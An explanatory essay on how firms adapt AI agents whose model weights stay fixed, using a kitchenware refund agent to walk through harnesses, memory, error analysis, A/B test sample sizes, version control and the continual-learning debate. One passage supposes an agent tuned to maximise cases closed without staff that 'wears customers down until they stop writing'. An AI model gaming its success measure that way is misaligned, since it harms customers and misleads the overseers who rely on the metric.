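# How organizations adapt around AI models whose weights do not change

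## What stays fixed and what a firm can change

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Most organizations that use one rent it from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs the model on its own machines and charges by use. A customer who dislikes the results cannot retrain the model but can change nearly everything around it: the instructions and documents that go in, the software the model can operate, the checks on what comes out, and the way staff work alongside it. People who study AI disagree about whether these changes can take the place of a model that learns from its own experience, as an employee does. The answer affects how fast AI can take over work and who controls the result.

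### A refund agent and its parts

Suppose an online kitchenware retailer handles refund requests with an AI agent, a model set up to take actions as well as answer questions. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and attaches a photograph.

The model is a network of simple units with an enormous number of connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network's output is useful. After that, they determine how the model responds to any input. The weights contain the model's information about English and about how shops generally treat broken kettles, but not this customer's order.

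The retailer therefore has to supply the particulars. The model's context is everything it is given for one task, including the retailer's standing instructions (the prompt), the customer's message and photograph, and a record of the steps so far. The refund policy may run to forty pages, nearly all of them irrelevant to this customer's kettle, so a search program finds the two paragraphs on damage in transit and adds them to the context, a step called retrieval. The model can only produce text, so it also needs a way to act. It requests the order record by writing a line in an agreed format, and ordinary software looks up the record and adds it to the context. This lookup is called a tool, and a second tool pays the refund.

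The code that runs all of this is the harness (some writers say scaffold). It assembles the context, passes it to the model, and then carries out or blocks the action the output calls for. If the output calls for a £140 refund and the retailer allows only £100 without approval, the harness stops the payment and sends the case to a member of staff. That limit does not depend on the model. Prompts, retrieval, tools, harness and permissions make up the configuration, which is everything the firm can change without changing the weights.

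In a post quoted by the technology outlet VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote of long-running agents that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Suppose a supervisor steps in at ten o'clock to explain that kettles from one supplier crack so often that nobody should ask for a photograph. Her explanation enters the context of that case only, so when the next cracked kettle arrives at eleven, the agent still asks for a photograph. Praise does not carry over either, because telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the online AI publication Transformer, points out.

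The retailer can still store the supervisor's lesson in several places outside the model's weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, sorts what the harness can carry into memory, skills and protocols. Memory is information that later sessions can read and add to, such as a note that this supplier's kettles crack. A skill is a procedure the model can call on, such as a small program that checks an order against a list of faulty batches. Protocols are standing rules and formats, so a new line in the prompt about photographs would count as one. The publication Transformer compares an AI system with such a store to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. He gets surprisingly far, but he has to reread the clues each time, just as the model has to reread what was stored.

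Storing information outside the weights has drawbacks. Hou and colleagues describe a gradient that runs from the weights through external memory to the context. Toward the context end, information is easier to write and easier for people to read, but recall is less reliable and space is more limited. Stores also get worse with age, as outdated documents and poor entries accumulate and retrieval starts to return them. If a retailer never deletes last year's extended Christmas returns policy, its agent will still apply it in March.

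### What "frozen" means

A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while it is in use. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic commits not to change the weights or configuration behind a model's identifier, which the customer's software sends with every request. An improved version gets a new identifier.

This guarantee does not cover the machinery that serves the model, which can still change. That machinery includes the safety classifiers that screen requests and the logic that picks each word from the model's output, and Anthropic warns that changes to it occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. Some model names are also pointers that a provider can move to a different model. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the name "chat-latest" moved to a newer model in June, August and October 2026, and OpenAI advises customers to build their products on other names. The log's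 entry for 25 September 2026 records that OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images, and that it recommended customers who rely on images run their tests again. A refund agent that judges photographs of broken goods, such as the kettle, could have changed its verdicts that day even though the model's name and the retailer's own code had stayed the same.

Weights stay fixed only between releases, and releases come quickly. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family on 9 July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Customers can put off switching to a new model, but not for long, because vendors also retire old ones, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, though previews may get as little as two weeks. It set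 11 December 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose identifier is dated 29 September 2025, and it withdrew the model on 30 November.

So the retailer can't decide what is in the weights or how long they remain available. It can choose its vendor and, within the notice period, the week it moves. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because it changes a model's weights by training it further for a particular use. Some firms do this, but OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, even from active customers, and a fine-tuned model goes out of service when its base model does.

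When a firm replaces its model, some of what it built around the old one may no longer be useful. *Scaling Managed Agents*, a post by Anthropic's engineers, observes that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added code to clear the context and start afresh. That code is useful only while the model has the habit. The supervisor's note about kettles should remain just as true under the next model, because it concerns a supplier. The proportion of each kind of content in a real harness is unknown. *DarwinX* (2026), which presents a research system that breeds and selects harnesses around a frozen model, acknowledges that it did not measure how much of a harness survives a change of model. The experiment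 would cost little, and it would show whether firms need to do this work once or at every release.

### Two senses of "continual learning"

Writers on the subject disagree about whether the refund agent learned anything when the retailer saved the supervisor's note, often without noticing that they mean different things by "learn."

In the older and narrower sense, learning is a change in the weights. Transformer uses the word this way when it argues that a deployed model can consult its notes but cannot learn from its mistakes, because it cannot update its weights. Continual learning then means that a model keeps updating its weights as new material arrives, without losing what it had before. Retaining old abilities is the hard part, because new training tends to overwrite them. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting and have known about it for more than 35 years.

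The wider sense of continual learning covers any lasting update to any part of a deployed AI system. Chase (2026), in *Continual learning for AI agents*, grants that most people mean updates to weights but argues that an agent can learn at the level of the model, the harness, or the stored instructions and skills that configure it for one user or company. Chase's firm, LangChain, sells tools for the second and third of these, so he has a stake in the broader definition, but it is still reasonable. Sampling ten draft replies and sending the best one does not count as learning under this definition, because it improves that reply but leaves the system unchanged.

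Hou and colleagues use the wide sense for their survey but add a separate condition, that the system's own experience must drive the change. They argue that when a person edits the rule file, the edit does part of the job of continual learning but isn't an instance of it. On this view, the retailer's saved note doesn't count because a person saved it, but the same note would count if an agent had written it unprompted. The observation is useful, but it combines two questions that are better kept separate. The first is whether the whole arrangement of people and software gets better at refunds over time, and the second is who or what decides what "better" means and which changes to make. A firm could get much better at refunds whether people made all of those decisions or none of them.

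Much of the dispute over continual learning is resolved once each party specifies whether the weights or something outside them were updated. The remaining disagreements are empirical, such as whether a page of notes can hold what an experienced refund clerk has learned in a year.

### Variation, selection and retention

Three concepts from the study of evolution describe well how improvement can happen without retraining. Variation means that different ways of doing a thing arise, selection means that something favours the ways that give better results, and retention means that the favoured ways persist. Together they create adaptive pressure, a push toward whatever selection rewards, even if nobody understands why the favoured ways did better.

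An experimental system from Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, shows the three parts with unusual clarity. The model stays frozen and only the harness changes. After the agent has worked on some tasks, an optimizer proposes a revised harness. Call the current harness H, the candidate H′, and the success rate on a set of current test cases P. The candidate replaces the current harness only if it meets these conditions:

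- P(H′) − P(H) ≥ δ, so that the gain on current tasks reaches a set minimum;
- the number of older cases that H solved and H′ fails is at most B;
- the output of H′ is valid, for instance in its format and its use of tools.

If no candidate qualifies, the firm keeps H. The limit B exists because a change outside the weights can also destroy old abilities. For example, a new rule that speeds up kettle refunds may pull the wrong policy paragraph into the context for knives. Kang and colleagues call this harness-level forgetting, and they measured it by running two versions of the system on ALFWorld, a simulated household with six kinds of chore. With B at zero, average final success was 61.7%, and performance on earlier chores had fallen from its best by 2.6% on average. With no limit on B, final success was 63.0% and the drop was 10.9%. Some forgetting occurred even with B at zero, presumably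 because the older cases are only a sample of what the harness used to do well. The test used one small model and 134 episodes, and the difference in final success is too small to rely on, though the difference in forgetting is harder to dismiss.

Adaptive pressure can act on the refund agent at several levels. Within a single task, the agent may try a lookup by surname, get an error, and try the order number instead. The error rules out the first method, and the result stays in the context until the session closes. Within the firm, staff or software try different prompts and rules, compare the outcomes and save what works, in a cycle that takes perhaps days or weeks. Among firms, retailers handle refunds differently, some lose money or customers as a result, and the better practice spreads as its users grow or as rivals copy them. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it may take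 years.

### Four tests for a substitute

On-the-job learning is the improvement that a worker gains from doing a task and carries over to the next one. For example, after some months a new refund clerk works faster, makes fewer mistakes, and can tell a cracked lid from a dropped one, though she might struggle to write down how. A firm with a frozen model has to answer four questions about anything it uses to replace this learning.

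Better notes and tools may take the agent from poor to good at routine refunds but still leave it worse than the clerk on unusual cases, if it lacks an ability that no text in the context supplies.

The gains last only if they survive the end of the session, the next edit to the harness and the vendor's next release. It also matters whether they build on one another. A clerk in the tenth month of a job draws on what they learned in the first nine, but a thousand unrelated notes may be little more useful than a hundred.

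The clerk adjusts after one bad afternoon, but the agent repeats its mistake on every case that comes in until the retailer notices the problem, agrees on a new rule and tests it, which could take six weeks.

In the system that Kang and colleagues built, the frozen model proposes changes to its own harness, while the researchers chose the tests that a change must pass. A retailer could divide the work in the same way, and its managers would then steer the agent mainly by choosing what to measure. If they score it by the share of requests it closes without help from staff, the firm will keep a version that wears customers down until they stop writing, because that version will score very well.

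## How a firm improves a system without retraining the model

Suppose the kitchenware retailer receives 1,000 refund requests a day. It counts a case as a success if the agent settles it correctly without help from staff and the customer does not have to write again within a week. The agent succeeds 70% of the time. To raise this rate, the retailer runs an organizational learning loop, in which it observes the agent's results, changes the configuration or the work process, tests the change, and keeps or drops it.

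### Recording runs and sorting the failures

The loop starts with traces, which are stored records of individual cases. Each trace contains everything the model received and produced, along with each tool call and its result. When a customer gets a wrong answer, the retailer needs the trace to see, for example, that the harness fetched last year's policy at the third step. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in November and December 2025, 89% reported some means of monitoring their agents and 62% could inspect individual steps, but only 52.4% ran tests on a fixed set of cases. LangChain sells monitoring tools and 63% of the respondents worked in technology, so firms in general probably monitor and test less.

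Someone then has to read the traces. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, recommend a procedure adapted from qualitative social research. A person who knows the work reads each trace and writes a free-form note on what went wrong, usually on the first failure only, because early mistakes cause later ones. If the agent looks up the wrong order, for example, what it writes about that order will also be wrong. Once the reader has been through about 30 traces, a model can search the rest for likely repeats, which the reader accepts or rejects. The reader groups the notes into categories, counts them, and stops when further traces reveal no new kinds of failure. As a rule of thumb, Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of roughly 100 varied traces. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the scoring criteria before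 looking at any data. A retailer that did so might measure politeness and fail to check whether its agent was paying refunds twice.

A varied pool helps the retailer discover kinds of failure, but it contains too many unusual cases to estimate how common each kind is. So the retailer also draws 100 cases at random and finds 30 failures. In ten, the agent asked for a photograph of a kettle that came from the supplier whose lids always crack. In eight, it applied last year's Christmas returns policy. In six, it asked the customer whether the parcel had arrived, because it had no access to the courier's records. In three, it paid twice after the payment system responded slowly. In the last three, a refund just over £100 waited so long for approval that the customer wrote again.

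These counts are rough. Paying twice may be the most expensive failure on the list, but the retailer hardly knows how often it happens, because three cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to over 8%.

### From symptom to cause

Knowing what went wrong often doesn't tell a team what to change. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 of 19 practitioners interviewed between February and May 2025 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. A tester told one team that its chatbot was patronizing. The team believed her but could not tell whether to change the tone instructions, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation. Numerical scores were no easier to act on, because a fault in the prompt, the retrieval or the model can produce the same low score, and sometimes only a combination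 of faults does. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks, social media and conferences, so 17 out of 19 is not an estimate of the rate across the industry.

The retailer can narrow down the cause of an error by rerunning a stored case with one part changed. In the Christmas returns example, if the current policy never reached the model's context, the fault lies in the document store or the search program. An engineer pastes in the right paragraph by hand and runs the case again. If the answer is now correct, the model can handle the case and the retailer should repair the retrieval. If the answer is still wrong, the engineer tries a clearer instruction and then a stronger model. If the model's output was correct but the retailer paid out the wrong amount, the fault is in the payment tool or the harness.

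Diagnosing a failure takes patience because a model's output varies from run to run. A failure that occurs in one run out of five has about a one-in-three chance of not appearing in five reruns, so an engineer may conclude that a useless change fixed it. Failures can also come from an interaction between parts of the system. A long prompt may lead the model to neglect a policy paragraph that it would follow in a shorter one, yet neither the prompt nor the paragraph looks wrong when the engineer checks it alone.

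A firm that cannot complete this step has wasted its effort on the earlier ones. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) derives this result in a small economic model. If the firm cannot adjust its repairs to what an evaluation reveals, the evaluation has no value and the firm still bears its cost.

### What each remedy can repair

Six kinds of change are open to the retailer, and they suit different failures.

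| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | A rule the model could follow but nobody had stated, such as asking for no photograph with this supplier's kettles | Missing facts, and actions that must never happen |
| New or corrected document | A missing or outdated fact, such as last year's returns policy | Searches that fail to fetch the document, and misreadings of it |
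| New tool | Information or actions out of the agent's reach, such as the courier's records | Errors in those records, and poor choices about when to use the tool |
| Changed control code | Errors that a fixed rule can detect, such as a second payment on one order | Errors that take judgement to detect |
| Altered permission | Harm from actions the agent should not take alone, or delay from needless approvals | The quality of the agent's judgement |
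| Redesigned work step | Delays and errors that the process causes, whoever carries it out | A model too weak for the steps that remain |

A prompt edit takes minutes, but it only makes the right output more likely. That is good enough for photographs but not for preventing double refunds, so the retailer should have the harness check for an earlier refund and block a second one. The block works under any model because ordinary code can detect two refunds on one order, though it can't tell whether a lid cracked in the post or the customer dropped it.

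If the retailer raises the agent's refund limit from £100 to £120, the three slow cases go through at once, but so do any wrong refunds between those amounts. If it lowers the limit, staff catch more mistakes but customers wait longer. Either way, the agent makes the same judgements, and the retailer changes only how many of them a person reviews.

None of these changes gives the model an ability it lacks. The retailer can split a hard judgement into easier ones or hand it to a person. A firm that trains its own models can also retrain them on feedback from staff, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, tried in a pilot at Airbnb. Support staff compared pairs of suggested replies as they worked, recorded whether they used a suggestion and why, judged whether the retrieved documents were relevant, and flagged missing knowledge. Airbnb used this feedback to update its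 models and cut the retraining cycle from months to weeks. The retailer could collect the same feedback, but someone would have to turn it into documents, rules and tools.

### Testing on stored cases

The retailer now has a candidate version with a new line about photographs, an up-to-date policy store, a courier lookup and a block on double payments. Before releasing it to customers, the retailer runs it on an evaluation set, a fixed collection of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. The cases come from old traces and should include the failures that prompted the change, plus a larger number of cases that the agent already handled well, because a change can break those. Code can score the sum refunded, but a human reviewer or a second model needs to judge tone. The retailer should also keep some cases hidden from its engineers, who may otherwise write prompts that suit the test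 better than the customers.

Because both versions are tested on the same cases, a fairly small set can detect a real difference. Suppose that on 200 cases the new version succeeds on 14 that the old one failed, and fails on 4 that the old one got right. The other 182 don't help determine which is better. If the two versions were equally good, a split as lopsided as 14 to 4 would occur only about 3% of the time. The net gain is five percentage points. Detecting a gain that large with live customers, each of whom uses only one version, would take more than 1,300 customers per version.

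A stored test saves time only if its cases resemble the live ones. The ride-hailing company Lyft tested an agent on simulated riders but got poor results after launch, according to *Production is the New Prototype*, conference notes by the consultancy 8th Light. The simulated riders were patient and gave plenty of detail, while real riders answered in a word or two. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports a more encouraging trial, in which real customers used ten variants of an agent for card-delivery questions. Variants that scored higher on the stored tests also tended to do better with customers. This supports using such tests to weed out bad versions. It is weaker evidence that they can rank two close candidates, since successive versions of one product tend to improve on every measure together.

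Large evaluation sets are expensive to rerun after every change. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied an analytics agent with tens of thousands of monthly users and a full set of about 520 questions. Using 200 questions, chosen one at a time based on earlier answers, reproduced the full score with an average error of 1.03 percentage points. The deployed version nevertheless used fixed subsets balanced by difficulty, because these were simpler to run. A firm can still detect a broken agent with an error of about one point, but that error would obscure a one-point improvement.

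Differences in severity between human scorers can hide a system's improvement. Zhang and Esposito documented this at micro1, a recruitment firm whose agent, Zara, conducts live job interviews by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. A second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations below the first, a large gap that kept the raw average almost flat. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for who had done the scoring, the agent's measured reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. They recommend that two people score part of every batch so that the firm can measure the difference between them. They give the same advice for model judges, whose severity can shift with each new version.

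### The arithmetic of an A/B test

Stored cases can't show whether customers accept the new version's answers, because those customers never saw them. To find out, the retailer needs an A/B test, which sends cases at random to the old and new versions and compares the results. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a careful design. The study randomized by customer, so that both groups experienced the same season and promotions. One pool of staff took the difficult cases from both groups, and the study checked that the groups were similar before the test began.

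The retailer can calculate how long such a test must run. Let p be the current success rate, d the improvement the retailer wants to detect, and n the number of cases in each group, or arm. The measured rate in each arm varies by chance around the true rate, with variance p(1−p)/n. The difference between the two arms' measured rates has twice that variance, so its standard error is √(2p(1−p)/n).

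Two conventions then settle n. At a 5% significance level, the retailer declares a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which chance alone would produce in one test out of twenty. With 80% power, a true improvement of size d passes that bar four times out of five, and for this d has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the bar. So d must equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

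n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × p(1−p)/d² ≈ 16p(1−p)/d².

Detecting a rise from 70% to 72% takes 16 × 0.21 / 0.0004, or 8,400, cases per arm. The two arms together need 16,800 cases, or about 17 days at 1,000 cases a day. The retailer could run at most 21 such tests a year, one after another, and would miss a fifth of the real two-point improvements among them. It could shorten the tests by stopping each one as soon as the new version pulled ahead, but every extra look at the results would raise the risk of mistaking chance variation for an improvement.

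A small shop with 20 refund requests a day would need 840 days to run the same test, longer than the sixteen months for which OpenAI will have kept GPT-5 available. In a month, the shop could detect only an improvement of about eleven points or more. Halving the improvement quadruples the number of cases needed, so the shop can confirm large gains but never the series of small ones that might gradually put a big retailer ahead. It has to rely on stored cases and its owner's judgement, or copy what larger firms have tested.

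Even the large retailer can't quickly measure whether a change reduces rare failures. Suppose one refund in 1,000 goes to a fraudster and a change halves that rate. With p set midway between the two rates, the formula gives about 48,000 cases per arm to detect the improvement, which would take 96 days. Evaluation sets don't help unless somebody deliberately adds fraud cases to them. If an agent makes no such mistake in 300 ordinary cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%. For rare failures, the retailer does better to reason about what could go wrong and write a limit into the harness than to wait for test results.

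Some outcomes also take time to measure. The retailer's definition of success includes a week without a second message, so the last results of a 17-day test come in on about day 24. If it wants to know whether customers buy again within 90 days, it will wait 107 days, which is longer than the 60 days' minimum notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model. Most firms would settle for a quicker measure and hope that it correlates with the outcome they care about.

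A change to a system may improve one measure and worsen another. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an A/B test of a customer-support agent, planned for eight days, with 17,552 conversations in one arm and 17,745 in the other. The share of conversations handled without an operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, while the average satisfaction score fell from 4.45 to 4.38. The researchers had trained the new agent's weights, so the gain is not evidence that changes around a frozen model work. But a retailer that made only such changes could easily get the same mixed result and would have to decide which measure matters more. The researchers also limited the uncertainty about one of several changes made at once. The new agent had a tool that the old bot lacked, but used it in only 2.0% of conversations, so the tool could account for at most 2 of the 17.5 points.

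### Release and version control

If the new version passes, the retailer might give it to 5% of customers, then to half, then to all, and watch for trouble at each stage. It keeps the system under version control, storing every version with its date, its author and the reason for the change, so that it can go back to an earlier one. A version of an agent consists of the prompt, the documents, the tool definitions, the harness code, the permissions and the model identifier. An engineer who restores last week's prompt but keeps this week's documents gets a combination that nobody has tested. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't recover money that the agent has already paid out.

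Even complete records do not explain every change in an agent's performance. At micro1, Zhang and Esposito found that Zara's reliability changed substantially between the firm's logged releases. Possible reasons include unlogged settings, a vendor changing a model without changing its name, and a different mix of applicants. They estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from this drift is as large as the biggest change they saw around any release, though the estimate is imprecise and depends on a few sudden jumps. If the retailer's agent drifts at a similar rate, a 17-day test followed by a staged release would take up much of the period in which the test results can be trusted.

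In the same study, the agent conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, more than enough for frequent A/B tests, yet the firm made only three production releases that affected the agent's behaviour in about five months. The first, on 12 April, combined a new voice model with a rewritten speech component and a large revision of the prompt, so nobody can tell how much of the later improvement came from the new model rather than the configuration. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to other technical tickets, which suggests that candidates noticed the improvement. Zhang and Esposito do not claim that the evaluation programme caused the improvement, because they had no comparable agent without one.

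A firm may have to restart the loop when it switches to a new model. The team behind the card-delivery agent had to adapt its prompts when it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The prompts had always left out some requirements, but this was hard to see because GPT-4.1 tended to fill them in. GPT-5 followed the text more strictly.

### What teams with deployed agents do

Few firms follow the whole cycle. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025 and later presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, gives the fullest account of what they do instead. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 agents, 14 in full production and 6 in pilots, and surveyed 306 practitioners online. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot. Every question was optional,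 so the number of answers varies by result.

| Practice | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Use models off the shelf, without changing their weights | 70% (14) | 20 case studies |
| Write prompts by hand, sometimes with a model's help | 79% | 53 survey answers |
| Use an automated prompt optimizer | 9% | 53 survey answers |
| Let the agent take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
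| Use human review to evaluate the agent | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Use a model as judge | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| Work without a benchmark set | 75% (15) | 20 case studies |

A benchmark here means a curated set of tasks with expected answers. The 15 teams without one relied on A/B tests, feedback from users and experts, and monitoring of live cases. Some had good reasons for not having a benchmark. One company adapted its agent so heavily to each client that no common set of tasks would fit, and teams in regulated fields had no public data and spent months collecting and labelling their own. An insurance team learned of its agent's mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. But A/B tests are a poor substitute in many of these settings because the agents have too few users. Of the 35 survey respondents who gave a number of users, 43% served only hundreds.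 With 300 users and one case from each, an A/B test could not detect a change smaller than 15 points, so in practice such teams must depend on the opinions of the people who use or check the agent.

Teams told the researchers that they preferred simple methods because they could control and understand them. That helps explain why teams wrote prompts by hand and why only one of the 20 had explored automated optimization. It also explains why the agents had little autonomy. Of the 20 agents, 16 followed a sequence of tasks that people had laid out in advance, and 47% of the survey answers put the limit at under five steps. Teams also thought prompting a vendor's model was safer than training one, because prompting needs fewer examples and holds up better when the vendor upgrades the model. Upgrades still caused problems, because the prompts, harness and tests had all come to depend on the behavior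 of a particular model. Newer releases broke workflows, and some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

These figures come from a small sample that was not random. Pan and colleagues recruited companies through their own network and then by referral, and they advertised the survey at events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, in an online course and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Even with a random sample of 31, the 74% figure for human review would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues describe these teams as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, so the answers show only that the teams used it. They present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

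The study is also weak evidence that simplicity makes agents succeed, because its main analysis leaves out agents that never reached users. Research prototypes in the wider survey ran for more steps, which fits the study's explanation, but prototypes may run longer just because nothing is at stake. The fieldwork predates every GPT-6 model, and the limit on steps is the figure most likely to have changed since, because models can now work longer without help.

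LangChain surveyed a larger but equally self-selected group a few weeks after that fieldwork ended, and its results were similar. Of its respondents, 57% did no fine-tuning. Among organizations that tested their agents, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used a model as judge. An older vendor survey, Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), found that 70% of regulated enterprises and 41% of unregulated ones updated the software around their agents at least every three months. Some of these updates only replaced one supplier's tools with another's, so frequent updates don't necessarily mean that a firm is learning.

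### Redesigning the work

A better agent saves little time if its output then waits for a meeting. GitLab, which sells software for building and releasing code, advises firms in an online playbook to reshape a process before adding an agent. The firm first lists every step and writes down why it exists. It keeps the steps that bring the work closer to a result someone relies on, and considers removing those that only coordinate people or make up for slow manual work. It then adds the steps that an agent makes necessary, mainly checks on its output, and writes down the requirements and the definition of "done" that experienced staff used to keep in their heads.

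The playbook's example is an unnamed organization in which a board met twice a week to approve every change to live software. A change had to wait for the next meeting if someone with a question about it was absent. Teams responded by making each change bigger to get more through each meeting, which made the changes riskier. The organization concluded that the board's real purpose was to ensure that someone other than the author approved each change. It abolished the meeting and built that rule into the software, with named fields for who requested, reviewed and approved each change. Large changes went to two human reviewers, while low-risk fixes could pass with only an automated review. Approval time fell from about four weeks to under an hour, and later audits found no problem with the new process.

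This is the company's own account, and GitLab has a commercial interest in its conclusion because its products can support this kind of workflow. The account omits dates and the number of changes. Most of the saving seems to have come from abolishing the meeting, which the organization could have done without AI. The case is good evidence that a process can be the bottleneck, but it only weakly supports conclusions about what an agent adds once that bottleneck is gone.

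The retailer could treat its own approval queue in the same way. It needs a second party to check large payments, and currently does this by holding refunds over £100 for a supervisor who clears them twice a day. The harness could instead send her each case as it arises, with the photograph, the order record and the policy paragraph attached, and let a second automated check clear those that match a known faulty batch. Customers would get their money sooner and she would read far fewer cases. But reading the queue is also how she noticed that one supplier's kettles kept cracking.

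## The view that models must learn on the job

The supervisor noticed the cracked kettles without being asked to compare suppliers. Some writers on AI think that learning of this kind is most of what makes an employee worth hiring, and that better prompts, documents and tools cannot replace it. If they are right, the retailer's agent will remain useful but limited until a model can learn from the cases it handles.

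Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has done much to spread this view. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, drew on more than a hundred hours of building small tools for his show. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He wanted models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. These short, text-only tasks ought to suit a language model very well. He scored the results at five out of ten, which would be respectable for a new employee, but the models did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. Patel concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise.

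Patel compared prompting to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. When a student makes her first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. When he fails, the teacher refines the notes for a third. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

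The argument contains three claims: that people cannot write down much of what they know, that a model's context cannot hold enough connected knowledge, and that engineers cannot attend to every small task in a job. These claims describe problems that need different solutions. A longer context, for example, would not help a firm whose engineers have no time left.

### Skill that nobody can write down

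Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully state. Examples include a saxophonist's skill at playing and the refund clerk's ability to tell a cracked lid from a dropped one. If much of a job consists of such knowledge, a store of written lessons will always leave out something essential to doing it.

Patel's evidence from his own work is mixed. He describes a coding agent that summarized a long session and then reversed an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary omitted the reason for the improvement. That is a real failure, but it isn't a case of tacit knowledge, because somebody could have written the reason down in a sentence.

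When Patel writes essays with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it the result. Its suggestions for the next paragraph then start to improve. He complains that this grasp of his taste disappears when the session ends. But the model learned his taste from examples, without being told any rules, and a harness can store examples. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the same problem, observes that a handful of demonstrations can teach a model a new writing style within one session. Patel could save his rewritten paragraphs and place a dozen of them in the context each morning. It is unclear whether a dozen would teach the model as much as an editor learns in six months, and somebody would have to choose which dozen suited the day's essay.

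The saxophone comparison is good evidence against relying on written instructions, but weaker evidence against relying on stored text in general. It mostly holds for skills that depend on sound, movement or fine visual judgement, because a text record leaves out so much of them.

### Knowledge that does not fit in the context

A screenshot record of a worker's first six months would be far too long for a model's context. Context is measured in tokens, the short units into which software cuts text and images, and Transformer put the longest widely offered contexts at one to two million tokens in January 2026. *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that a million tokens of screenshots record at most half an hour of computer work, ten million about six hours, and ten billion eight months. The eight-month figure implies an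 agent that works day and night. A clerk works closer to 1,000 hours in the first six months, but recording them at the same rate would still take well over a billion tokens.

Epoch AI also offers a far more hopeful estimate, that around 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience if text and audio are enough to represent it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, noting that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. The gap between half an hour and several weeks comes almost entirely from whether one thinks a worker needs to keep the whole screen or only the words.

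Patel objected that context lengths had grown little in the previous two years and that users report worse results when the context gets very long. Amodei replied that making contexts longer is an engineering problem. He said quality can drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones, and that the solution is to train on long contexts and find enough memory to serve them.

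Even unlimited context might not be enough. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) distinguishes information, which helps in keeping track of what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about a subject. He argues that no set of notes given to a 15-year-old could replace the twenty years in which she becomes a world expert, because each thing she learns changes how she takes in the next. As a test, he proposes giving a model a giant textbook, in its context, on a new field of science wildly unlike anything in its training data. He is confident that the model could not understand, criticize and extend the field.

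When a program such as AlphaZero teaches itself a board game, it changes its weights after each round of play, and after a million games it plays in ways that it could not at the start. Byrnes argues that a language model with fixed weights would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary internal activity while it reads. He accepts that it can imitate a few steps of learning this way, citing research from 2022 that found as much, but he doubts that it can imitate millions. He thinks the only practical way to find out where a long course of learning leads is to carry it out by actually changing the weights.

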